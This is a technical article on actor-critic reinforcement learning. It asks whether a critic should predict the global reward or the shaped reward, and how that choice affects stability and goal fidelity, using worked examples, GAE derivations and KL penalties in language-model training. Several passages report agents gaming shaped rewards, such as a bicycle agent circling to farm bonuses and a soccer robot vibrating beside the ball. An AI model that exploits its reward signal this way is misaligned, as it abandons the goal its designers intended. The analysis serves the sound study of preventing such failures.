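# Separating a critic trained on the global reward from the agent's shaped reward: effects on learning stability and goal fidelity

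## Critics, shaped rewards and the global objective

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. Many methods train a policy, which chooses the actions, alongside a critic, which predicts how much reward the policy will go on to collect. These predictions guide changes to the policy. Designers often add extra rewards to the one that defines the goal when they train the policy, because it can learn too slowly from that one alone. They must then decide whether the critic should predict the combined reward or only the one that defines the goal.

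A simulated team of robot bodyguards gives a concrete case. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, had four bodyguards escort a VIP past ten bystanders. At every step all four receive the same team reward,

$$r_{\text{team}} = -1 + \prod_k (1 - RT_k),$$

where $RT_k$ is the threat that bystander $k$ poses to the VIP, given where the bodyguards stand. If nobody poses a threat, the reward is 0. If two bystanders pose threats of 0.2 and 0.5, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and every bodyguard receives −0.6. Each bodyguard also has a reward of its own: 0 while it keeps within a set range of distances from the VIP, and −1 when it comes too close or strays too far.

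The team reward is a global reward, which defines what the designer or the whole team wants. The distance reward acts as a shaping signal, which is anything designers add to the global reward to guide learning, such as a hint, an exploration bonus, a penalty or an individual reward. The sum of the two is the shaped reward. The term "shaping signal" fits the distance reward a little loosely, because the distance rule represents a social norm that the designers also care about. A hint that matters only during training is a clearer example.

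### Returns, values and advantages

The standard vocabulary, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, starts from the state: a description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the VIP, the bystanders and the team. The policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside it, usually the weights of a neural network. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

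$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of −1 two steps from now contributes −0.81 to the return.

The value $V(s)$ is the policy's average return from state $s$. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. If stepping left leads to an average return of −3 and the policy's average from the same state is −4, stepping left has an advantage of +1. The advantages in each state average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

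In its simplest form, the policy gradient, the direction in which to change $\theta$ so that the expected return $J$ rises, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \,\right].$$

The second factor is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely, and the advantage scales the update and sets its sign. Actions that are better than average become more likely, and worse ones become less likely. The advantage depends on which reward goes into the sum, so the bodyguards have one advantage function for the team reward and another for the shaped reward. The same action can be good under one and bad under the other.

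Nobody knows the true values in advance, so the critic has to learn them. It could wait until an episode ends and compare its prediction with the return that actually came in. More often it uses bootstrapping, which puts the critic's own prediction in place of rewards not yet observed. After one step the critic moves its estimate $V(s_t)$ towards the target $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The gap between target and estimate,

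$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

doubles as a rough estimate of the advantage. Generalised advantage estimation, a widely used refinement, combines the gaps from successive steps by the rule $A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, decides how far observed rewards count before the critic's prediction takes over. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses a single observed reward. At $\lambda = 1$ it uses all of them up to the end of the episode. Higher settings make the estimate noisier but less dependent on the critic's errors.

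### The two jobs of a critic

A critic can serve as a baseline. The return that follows an action varies a great deal from one attempt to the next, for reasons that have nothing to do with the action: a bystander happened to wander off, say. Subtracting the critic's prediction for the state removes much of this noise, and it does so without tilting the gradient. For any baseline $b(s)$ that depends only on the state, the subtracted part has an average of

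$$b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

since the probabilities always sum to one. Nothing in this argument requires the baseline to be accurate, or even to predict the right reward. A critic that does only this job can make learning noisier or quieter, but on average it cannot send the policy somewhere else.

The other job is to supply the policy's gradient. In the deterministic methods that Murphy describes, the policy outputs one definite action $\mu_\theta(s)$, such as a direction and speed of movement, and the critic estimates $Q(s,a)$. The update asks how the critic's estimate would change if the action shifted slightly, and adjusts the policy accordingly:

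$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} \,\right].$$

This formula contains no reward term. Rewards affect the policy only through the critic, so a shaping signal that no critic predicts has no effect on the policy unless the designer adds it to the policy's loss as a separate term. The bodyguards learn by a method of this kind, so the reward their critic is trained on determines what they optimise.

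With bootstrapping, the critic's prediction stands in for future rewards in the advantage estimate, so the critic is no longer purely a baseline. It also supplies part of the signal used to update the policy, and its share grows as $\lambda$ falls.

### Why designers shape rewards, and what can go wrong

Many tasks have a sparse global reward, which gives the agent feedback only on the rare occasions when it happens to succeed. Designers therefore replace the reward $R$ with $R + F$, where the shaping signal $F$ gives feedback more often. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) notes that this kind of shaping contributed to state-of-the-art play in the video game Dota 2, but also collects cases where shaping failed.

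The best-known example involves a bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and drive it to a goal, with an added reward for moving towards the goal. As Forbes and colleagues recount it, the agent found that it could ride in circles and collect this reward indefinitely without arriving. This can happen whenever the reward for approaching is larger than the penalty for retreating. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each metre closer and loses nothing for each metre further away. Each lap that takes the bicycle ten metres nearer and then ten metres back adds 10 to its total reward, and the agent can repeat the lap for as long as it avoids reaching the goal.

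A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Exploration bonuses have a similar weakness, because an agent rewarded for situations it cannot predict may stay in front of a screen of flashing random images. In these cases the learning algorithm worked correctly and found behaviour that scored well on $R + F$ but badly on $R$.

One remedy is to scale down the shaping signal until the bad behaviour disappears, though this also gives up some of the signal's help. Another is to use only potential-based signals, which equal the discounted change in some function of the state and leave the optimal policy unchanged. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known shaping failures to signals that are not potential-based. Many useful signals, including individual rewards within a team, do not have this form,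 which is one reason to ask whether a different choice of critic could limit the harm.

### What a critic predicts and what it takes as input

"Global critic" has two meanings in the literature. It can mean a global-reward critic, which is trained only on the global reward, whatever the policy is optimising. It can also mean a centralised critic, which takes in information from all agents, whichever reward it predicts.

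In the bodyguard experiment, a centralised critic is not always a global-reward critic. The baseline, an established algorithm called MADDPG, gives each bodyguard a centralised critic that takes in the whole team's observations and actions. Here, that critic predicts a weighted mixture of the team reward and the bodyguard's own distance reward, so it is not a global-reward critic. Sheikh and Bölöni's alternative uses one shared critic that takes in everybody's observations and actions and predicts only the team reward, so it is both centralised and a global-reward critic. Each bodyguard also has a second critic, which takes in only that bodyguard's observation and action and predicts only its distance reward. Moving from the baseline to the alternative therefore changes the critics' inputs, their number and the rewards they predict, all at once. With a single agent, there is no other agent's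 information to include, so the only question is which reward the critic predicts.

### Four arrangements

Designers have connected the global and shaped rewards to the critic and the policy in four main ways. In the table, $r$ is the global reward and $F$ is the shaping signal.

| Arrangement | What the critic predicts | What the policy optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Matched critic | $r + F$ | $r + F$ |
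| Global-reward critic, with the shaping signal given to the policy only | $r$ | $r$ through the critic, $F$ directly |
| One critic per reward | $r$ in one critic, $F$ in another | a combination of the two predictions |
| Global-reward critic that produces or corrects the shaping signal | $r$ | $r$ plus an $F$ that depends on the critic |

A designer who adds the shaping signal to the environment's reward and runs a standard algorithm unchanged gets the matched critic by default. For the bodyguards, the combined reward is $\alpha\, r_{\text{team}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{own}}$, and the designer has to choose $\alpha$. Sheikh and Bölöni object that finding a good value takes time and that the right balance differs between settings, since some crowds require more attention to security than others.

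Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a common algorithm, already has a version of a shaping signal that goes to the policy alone. It often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. In the form that Murphy gives, the bonus enters the policy's loss, while the critic's target remains $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, without the bonus. The bonus therefore encourages varied actions in the current state but doesn't steer the policy toward later states where it could vary them more, because no part of the system predicts future bonuses.

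With one critic per reward, each reward gets its own long-range prediction, and the designer combines the two when updating the policy. Because expected returns add, two perfectly accurate critics with the same discount factor and the full state as input would sum to exactly what a matched critic predicts for $r + F$. Any benefit therefore has to come from the critics being imperfect in real training, where a dense, easy reward and a sparse, hard one may be easier to learn separately than together. In the bodyguard experiment, the two-critic version earned more global reward than the baseline, but the two differed in other ways, so the cause is hard to isolate.

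The remaining arrangement derives the shaping signal from the critic. Forbes and colleagues report that Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the optimal value function for the global reward, $V^*$, as the state function in potential-based shaping when it is known. The signal is then $F = \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which rewards the agent for moving from state $s$ to a more promising state $s'$. In practice $V^*$ is rarely known, so a learned critic has to replace it. Murphy describes a related method that multiplies a hand-made shaping signal by a learned weight for each state and action. It tunes these weights on performance at the original task, so that the influence of unhelpful signals can shrink. A critic of the global reward is one way to estimate that performance.

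### Measuring stability and fidelity

Learning stability means that training improves without oscillation, divergence or collapse, and does so across random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that make training runs differ. Experimenters measure it by training the same system from several seeds, recording the return throughout each run, and checking the spread between runs, the size of any drops from the best return, and the share of runs that fail outright.

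Averaging across seeds can hide instability. Sheikh and Bölöni used eight seeds but judged stability from individual runs, because the average smoothed over the swings they were looking for. Murphy relays a recommendation to use the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results. This is a more robust measure of typical performance, but it is poorly suited to studying stability because it would exclude the one seed in eight that collapses.

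Experimenters also have to rule out causes of instability unrelated to shaping. Training can diverge when a method combines neural networks, bootstrapping and data from an older or different policy, whichever reward the critic predicts. Shaping signals that change during training, such as an exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent's surroundings become familiar, add to the difficulty by changing what the critic has to predict. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists the relation between the speed of such changes and the stability of the learner as unresolved.

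Goal fidelity is how well the trained policy does on the global reward rather than the shaped one. It can be measured by running the finished policy and adding up $r$ without $F$. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained agents to reach a destination, counting anything within 100 metres as arrival, and in some experiments gave early rewards from 200 metres inwards. At 150 metres an agent received half the reward for arriving. Each location gave a reward only once, and only if the agent was getting closer, to prevent it from collecting rewards around the goal as the bicycle agent had done. Even so, a longer route could earn slightly more than a short one. The published scores therefore include only the rewards for reaching the goal, which also makes agents trained with and without shaping comparable.

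Learning can be stable even when the agent fails to pursue the global objective. If a bicycle agent learns to ride in the same circle from every seed because circling earns shaped reward, its learning is perfectly stable but it has no goal fidelity. A learning curve that plots the shaped reward would still show steady improvement.

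## What the mismatch does to the policy update

Suppose a designer adds a shaping signal $F$ to the policy's reward but trains the critic on the global reward $R$ alone. Let $V_R(s)$ and $V_F(s)$ be the expected global reward and the expected shaping signal that the current policy collects from state $s$. A perfect matched critic would predict $V_R + V_F$, the return the policy is optimising, but a perfect global-reward critic predicts only $V_R$. More training cannot remove the difference of $V_F$, because the global-reward critic already predicts its own target correctly.

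The effect on the policy update depends on how heavily the algorithm relies on the critic's predictions, which a small example can illustrate. An agent chooses once between two paths, A and B, with equal probability, and follows the chosen path to its end. Path A earns a global reward of 1 at the end and no shaping bonus. Path B earns no global reward but gives a shaping bonus of 0.4 on each of three steps, 1.2 in total. The designer wants A, but the shaped reward favours B. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and exact critics, $V_R$ is 0.5 and $V_F$ is 0.6 at the start, so a matched critic predicts 1.1.

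### Full returns turn the gap into noise

At $\lambda = 1$, with complete episodes, the algorithm adds up every reward that came in and uses the critic only once:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l (r_{t+l} + F_{t+l}) - V_R(s_t).$$

The sum contains the whole shaping signal. The critic's prediction depends only on the state, so it acts only as a baseline and does not change the average gradient. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version, in which the baseline may also depend on earlier states and actions. The update therefore still points, on average, towards higher $R + F$, as it would with a matched critic.

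In the example, the global-reward critic gives A an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and B an advantage of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The matched critic gives A −0.1 and B +0.1. With either critic, B's advantage is 0.2 higher than A's.

The two critics' updates differ in noise. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing B over A. Each episode's update is the advantage multiplied by +0.5 if the agent chose B or −0.5 if it chose A. With the matched critic, the update is +0.05 either way. With the global-reward critic, it is +0.35 after B and −0.25 after A. These also average +0.05, but their standard deviation is 0.3, six times the average. The agent needs 36 episodes to reduce the standard error to the size of the average.

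More generally, replacing the matched critic with a global-reward critic raises every advantage estimate in state $s$ by $V_F(s)$. Writing $z$ for $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$ and $A$ for the shaped advantage, the variance of a single update in that state changes by

$$V_F(s)^2\, \mathbb{E}\|z\|^2 + 2 V_F(s)\, \mathbb{E}\left[A \|z\|^2\right].$$

The first term grows with the square of the gap. The second can have either sign, so a small gap may reduce the noise, but a large one will not.

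*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) considers a close parallel in language-model training, a loss in which every token of an answer shares one baseline, set by the prompt, instead of having a separate value for each position. This leaves the average gradient unchanged but increases the noise. The analysis assumes that the baseline is fixed in advance. According to the paper, a baseline fitted to the same attempts it is subtracted from needs a separate argument.

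Many implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. In a large batch of choices between A and B, the mean advantage under the global-reward critic is about 0.6, the value of $V_F$ at the start. Subtracting it leaves −0.1 and +0.1, the same advantages the matched critic gives, and removes the extra noise.

This works so well because the example has only one state in which the agent makes a choice. With more states, subtracting a batch average removes the average gap but leaves its variation between states. If $V_F$ is 0.6 in half of the states and 0 in the rest, the subtraction removes 0.3 everywhere and leaves offsets of +0.3 and −0.3. Real shaping signals usually vary in this way; for instance, the expected novelty bonus is higher in unexplored areas than in familiar ones.

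Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation changes the weight of the global reward in the update. If adding $F$ doubles the standard deviation, the division halves that weight. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, ran into this problem with a bonus for actions that were common in the agent's best past episodes. They tried to predict whether the bonus would help or hurt the global return by checking whether it tended to go to actions with a high global advantage. On 800 small random problems, with shaped and unshaped advantages each divided by their own standard deviation, the check predicted the direction of the effect 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. In a separate experiment, dividing both by the unshaped standard deviation raised the agreement from 51.2% to 88.0%. The derivations that follow leave out normalisation, so they describe the update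 before this rescaling.

### Bootstrapping turns λ into a discount factor for the shaping signal

Below $\lambda = 1$, the critic's predictions replace some of the observed rewards. Adding $F$ to the reward changes each one-step gap from $\delta_t$ to

$$r_t + F_t + \gamma V_R(s_{t+1}) - V_R(s_t) = \delta_t + F_t.$$

Generalised advantage estimation adds up these gaps with weights $(\gamma\lambda)^l$, so the shaping signal separates out:

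$$\hat A_t^{R+F} = \hat A_t^{R} + \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l F_{t+l}.$$

Pham and colleagues prove this decomposition for a critic that stays fixed while the algorithm computes the advantages. Their algorithm then also trains the critic on the shaped reward, so the critic gradually learns to predict the bonus, and the decomposition describes one update at a time. A global-reward critic never learns to predict the bonus, so the decomposition keeps the same meaning throughout training.

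A bonus $l$ steps ahead is weighted by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$, whereas a perfect matched critic would give it a weight of $\gamma^l$. At the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a bonus 20 steps ahead counts for 29% of its size instead of 82%, and one 50 steps ahead counts for 5% instead of about 60%. On average, the policy update therefore discounts the global reward by $\gamma$ per step and the shaping signal by $\gamma\lambda$, which gives the shaping signal a shorter horizon. If each bonus has size at most $b$, the bonuses can shift an advantage estimate by at most $b/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, or about $17b$ at these settings.

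Schulman and colleagues point out that lowering $\lambda$ introduces bias only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. That bias can fade as a matched critic improves, but with a global-reward critic it persists even when the critic is perfect, and $\lambda$ then helps define what the policy optimises.

The two-path example shows how much this can matter. On path A the global-reward critic predicts 0.5 before the choice and 1 after it, so the first gap is 0.5 and later gaps are zero. Its advantage is 0.5 at every $\lambda$. On path B the prediction falls from 0.5 to 0 while the first bonus adds 0.4, giving a gap of −0.1. Two more bonuses follow, so B's advantage is

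$$-0.1 + 0.4\lambda + 0.4\lambda^2.$$

| Critic | λ | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | The update favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-reward | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | A |
| Global-reward | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Global-reward | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.476 | A |
| Global-reward | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.641 | B |
| Global-reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | B |
| Matched | any | −0.1 | 0.1 | B |

The two advantages are equal at $\lambda = (\sqrt{7}-1)/2$, or about 0.82. Below that value the update moves the policy towards the path the designer wants, and above it towards the bonus. A designer who separated the critic to protect the global goal but left $\lambda$ at the usual 0.95 would get a policy that prefers B. With the matched critic the policy prefers B at every $\lambda$, which is correct under the shaped reward.

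The length of the recorded experience also matters, because even at $\lambda = 1$ the return estimate is unbiased for $R + F$ only if the data run to the end of the episode. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, often collects data in stretches of fixed length and uses the critic's prediction in place of the rewards after the cut. A global-reward critic's prediction leaves out the shaping bonuses, so the estimate omits every bonus after the cut. If the data on path B stop after two steps, B's advantage at $\lambda = 1$ falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the update favours A.

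Pham and colleagues tested how much it matters that a bonus spreads to earlier steps. They built a ten-step task in which the first action decides whether the agent succeeds at the end, and later actions recognisably reflect that decision. After 20 updates, an agent trained without a bonus succeeded 85.8% of the time. With the bonus applied only to the first step, the success rate was 10.2%. When the bonuses on later steps also counted towards the advantage of the first action, it was 98.3%. The test used neither PPO's clipping, which limits the size of policy changes, nor advantage normalisation, so neither can explain the difference.

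The same mechanism spreads a bad signal just as effectively. When the researchers corrupted 75% of the ranking used to select the best episodes, the success rate with the propagated bonus fell to 5.3%. A higher $\lambda$ gives distant shaping signals more influence, whether or not they point towards the global goal.

### A critic of action values leaves the shaping signal out

In deterministic methods, where the policy follows the gradient of $Q(s,a)$, a designer with a global-reward critic has to add the shaping signal to the policy's objective directly:

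$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_R(s, \mu_\theta(s)) + F(s, \mu_\theta(s))\,\right].$$

The states in this average come from recorded experience, and the update treats them as fixed, so $F$ influences only the action that earns it immediately. The entropy bonus in A2C has the same limited effect, as does the entropy term in a version of soft actor-critic (an algorithm that rewards varied actions) that omits the entropy reward from the critic's target.

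In the two-path example, this objective scores A at 1 and B at 0.4, because it leaves out B's second and third bonuses. A leads by 0.6, the same as at $\lambda = 0$. B would be chosen only if its first bonus exceeded 1.

The direct method also limits which signals a designer can use. A penalty on large motor commands is a known function of the action, so the algorithm can compute its gradient directly. A bonus for reaching an unfamiliar place depends on how the environment responds to the action, so computing its gradient requires a model of the environment. A bonus that depends only on the current state has no gradient with respect to the action, so adding it to the objective does not change the policy update.

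Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, give a precise account of what such an update misses. They start from the critic's residual, the amount by which its predictions fail to add up from one step to the next:

$$\delta(s,a) = \text{reward} + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right] - Q(s,a).$$

They prove that the true policy gradient equals the usual actor-critic update plus the policy gradient of a second problem whose reward is the residual. The residual is positive where the critic underestimates the return, so the added term encourages the policy to visit those states and take those actions.

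Their theorem covers any critic, including one trained on a different reward. If $Q_R$ is exact for $R$ and the policy's objective is $R + F$, everything in the residual cancels except $F$. The update therefore misses the entire policy gradient of the shaping signal, including its effect on which states the policy visits later. Adding $F$ to the policy's loss restores only the immediate part of that gradient.

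Wen and colleagues close the gap by training a second critic on the residual and adding its gradient to the policy update. They tested this on tasks without a shaping signal, so the residual came only from the first critic's errors. In FourRoom, a small grid world, the standard version took over 150,000 more steps than the corrected one to reach a similar final return (three seeds). On three simulated control tasks, the corrected version of soft actor-critic needed fewer steps to learn than the original, even when the original updated its critic ten times for each policy update (five seeds).

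These results suggest that the missing gradient can matter in practice, even when it comes only from ordinary critic errors. In the control tasks, the researchers had to cap the residual to keep the second critic stable. If the method were applied to shaped rewards, the residual would include $F$, and the same cap could cut off part of the shaping signal. If the first critic were exact, the second would learn to predict future $F$, which is the arrangement with one critic per reward.

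### Penalties in language-model training

Language models are a current example of a signal placed only in the loss. During reinforcement learning, designers often penalise a model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. They measure the drift by the KL divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities the two models give to the same text. For a whole answer, the KL divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

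A common implementation computes the gradient of each token's penalty separately. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that this gives at best part of the gradient, because an early token also affects which later tokens the model produces and how far they drift. The full gradient weights each token by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the answer. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same distinction.

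Suppose an opening word has a log-ratio of 0.1 but leads to a continuation whose log-ratios add up to 2. The token-level loss gives the opening word a weight of 0.1, and the full version gives it 2.1. With no discounting, the first weight corresponds to setting $\lambda$ to 0 for the penalty, and the second to setting it to 1. Tang and Munos report that including the later terms helps keep the model closer to the reference.

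How designers add the penalty to the loss also matters. Tang and Munos found that some open-source implementations differentiate an estimate of the penalty computed from the sampled tokens. If the estimate is the plain log-ratio, its gradient averages to zero, by the same identity that keeps a baseline from biasing the policy gradient, so the penalty adds only noise. In their small-scale tests, the divergence grew over time when this gradient was the only training signal. A popular alternative estimate pulls the model towards the reference, but it measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so training settles on a different policy from the intended one. Correct versions use the log-ratio as a weight on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ or average over all possible tokens before differentiating.

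### Potential-based signals are not automatically safe

Because potential-based signals leave the optimal policy unchanged, it is tempting to assume that any critic will do. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be the function of the state behind such a signal, so that $F_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Putting this form into the decomposition, and setting $\Phi$ to zero at the end of an episode, gives

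$$\sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l F_{t+l} = -\Phi(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda) \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \Phi(s_{t+l+1}).$$

The first term depends only on the current state, so it acts as a baseline. The second depends on where the action leads. At $\lambda = 1$ the second term vanishes, and the shaping signal affects only the noise in the policy update. When $\lambda$ is below 1, this term biases the policy towards states with a high potential.

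In another example, an agent chooses between paths C and D with equal probability, with $\gamma = 1$ and an exact global-reward critic. Path D earns a global reward of 1. Path C earns a global reward of 0, but passes through a state with a potential of 2 before it ends. All other potentials are zero. The agent receives +2 on entering that state and −2 on leaving it, so C's shaping rewards sum to zero. Yet C's estimated advantage is $1.5 - 2\lambda$, while D's is 0.5. For any $\lambda$ below 0.5, the update favours C, although both the global and the shaped reward favour D. At $\lambda = 0.95$, C's advantage is −0.4 and the update favours D.

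The mistake arises because the algorithm counts the +2 in full but gives less weight to the −2 that follows. A matched critic would predict the −2. Schulman and colleagues show that potential-based shaping changes the value function from $V$ to $V - \Phi$ and leaves the advantage unchanged. A designer who knows $\Phi$ can therefore subtract it from the global-reward critic's predictions without further training. The shaping signal then cancels at every step, so the advantage estimates are identical to those from unshaped training at any $\lambda$.

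Leaving the critic unadjusted is mathematically the same as training on the global reward alone and adding $\Phi$ to the critic's value estimate for every state. This could help early in training, when the critic has learned little, because a well-chosen $\Phi$ roughly predicts future reward. Once the critic is accurate, its estimates already include that reward, so adding $\Phi$ only counts it twice.

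Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, analyse critic errors of any kind and find that they enter the advantage in this same form. They bound the resulting bias in the average policy gradient by the largest critic error, times a limit on the size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, times

$$\gamma(1-\lambda) \sum_{j=0}^{H-2} (\gamma\lambda)^j,$$

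where $H$ is the length of the episode. The bound also applies to a general shaping signal if the critic's error is taken to be the missing $V_F$. It assumes fresh data from the current policy, a critic that stays fixed while the agent collects them, and the correct value at the end of the episode. Normalisation and clipping can add further errors.

The last factor shows how much a high $\lambda$ limits the damage. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it is 0.0975 in a three-step episode with $\gamma = 1$, but about 0.83 in a very long episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, where $\lambda = 0$ would give 0.99. A setting that nearly removes the problem in a short task may therefore do little in a long one. An agent that can enter a high-potential region and stay there for hundreds of steps would receive about 83% of the potential as a spurious advantage.

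No single value of $\lambda$ is safe for every shaping signal. A low value keeps the policy on path A in the first example but leads it to the wrong path in the second. The timing of the bonuses also matters. If path B gave a single bonus of 1.1 on its first step, the update would favour B at every $\lambda$, even with a global-reward critic. If the bonus were instead 0.02 on each of a hundred steps, 2 in all, the global-reward critic at $\lambda = 0.95$ would give B an advantage of about −0.1 and the update would favour A, whereas with a matched critic it would favour B. Separation can therefore preserve the global goal when small bonuses are spread over many steps, but fail when a few large ones come close to the decision.

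## The case for a critic that evaluates the same reward the policy optimises

With a matched critic, the designer chooses the shaped reward and the algorithm maximises it. If the critic is trained on the global reward instead, what the algorithm maximises also depends on $\lambda$, the length of the recorded data and the timing of the bonuses, as the two-path example showed.

### Why improvement depends on the match

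The classical proof that policies improve needs a critic of the right reward. Let $V'$ and $Q'$ be the current policy's values under $R + F$. Suppose a new policy chooses, in every state, only actions with $Q'(s,a) \ge V'(s)$. Then, following the new policy,

$$V'(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}[r_0 + F_0 + \gamma V'(s_1)] \le \mathbb{E}[r_0 + F_0 + \gamma(r_1 + F_1) + \gamma^2 V'(s_2)] \le \dots$$

Each step applies the same inequality to the next state. In the limit the right-hand side becomes the new policy's shaped return, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every starting state.

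If $V_R$ replaces $V'$ while $F$ stays in the reward, the chain shows only that the new policy's shaped return is no lower than the old policy's global return. Always taking path A meets this condition because its shaped return of 1 exceeds the old global return of 0.5, but it lowers the shaped return from 1.1 to 1. The designer might welcome that outcome, but the proof does not guarantee it.

A matched critic also credits an action with the bonuses it leads to later. For example, an agent that opens a door to unexplored rooms collects novelty bonuses only after it enters, and a critic that predicts those bonuses assigns a higher value to opening the door.

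The weakness of a matched critic is that if the shaped reward favours riding in circles, the critic helps the bicycle agent ride in circles. Supporters of this view therefore look for a shaped reward that an algorithm can maximise fully without harming the global goal.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng and colleagues supplied the main result. If $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state, then every policy that is optimal for $R + F$ is optimal for $R$, and the reverse. The proof rests on a telescoping sum. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

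$$(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)) + \gamma(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)) + \dots = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because each potential enters once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. The agent cannot change $\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the state it starts from. In a task without end, the other term vanishes as long as $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1.

The bicycle example shows the effect. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent gains by circling. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step of progress, the step forward still earns 2, but the step back earns −4. The loop then earns −2, the same as it would without shaping.

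When episodes can end in different states, the guarantee needs an extra condition, because the agent could otherwise steer towards an ending with a high potential. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero restores the guarantee (*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026). The potential may also change during training. In the method that Forbes and colleagues credit to Devlin and Kudenko, the designer evaluates each potential at its own time step, so the terms still cancel. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) extended the theorem to several agents with different rewards. Potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the sets of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone.

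The potential can be badly wrong without changing which policy is optimal. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model's scores of the agent's progress as the potential. They checked the policy-invariance theorem on a three-state task with four possible policies, and the same policy stayed best even with potentials 10 to 20 times the size of the reward. They say the result also holds for actor-critic methods if the value estimator uses the shaped reward consistently. A critic trained on the global reward does not meet that condition.

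The cancellation fails in their full system, which scores progress towards the current subgoal and switches to the next one when the agent completes it. The reward rule scores both states in a step against the old subgoal. If a completed subgoal scores 1 and the next one starts at 0, the agent is rewarded for the rise to 1 but not penalised for the drop to 0. Each completed subgoal therefore adds a net bonus, which can change the optimal policy. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would fix this. The three-state check had no subgoals, so it could not reveal the problem.

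### Shaping as a starting value for the critic

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained what a potential does for a learner with a matched value function. He compared two Q-learning agents, which keep a table of action values and choose actions by consulting it. One receives the shaping rewards and starts from a table $Q_0(s,a)$. The other receives no shaping but starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$. If both see the same experience, the error that drives each update is identical:

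$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ is the first agent's current table. The potentials come from the reward in one case and from the table in the other. By induction the two tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. That difference is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that depends only on the gaps between action values picks actions with the same probabilities for both agents. Picking the best action and occasionally exploring at random is such a rule.

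*PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on recovering the prompts behind generated images, proves in an appendix that the same holds for PPO if the designer subtracts $\Phi$ from the critic's starting values. Without that adjustment, a matched critic in effect starts with $\Phi$ as its first guess at the global value and can correct that guess as it learns, whereas a global-reward critic keeps the bias.

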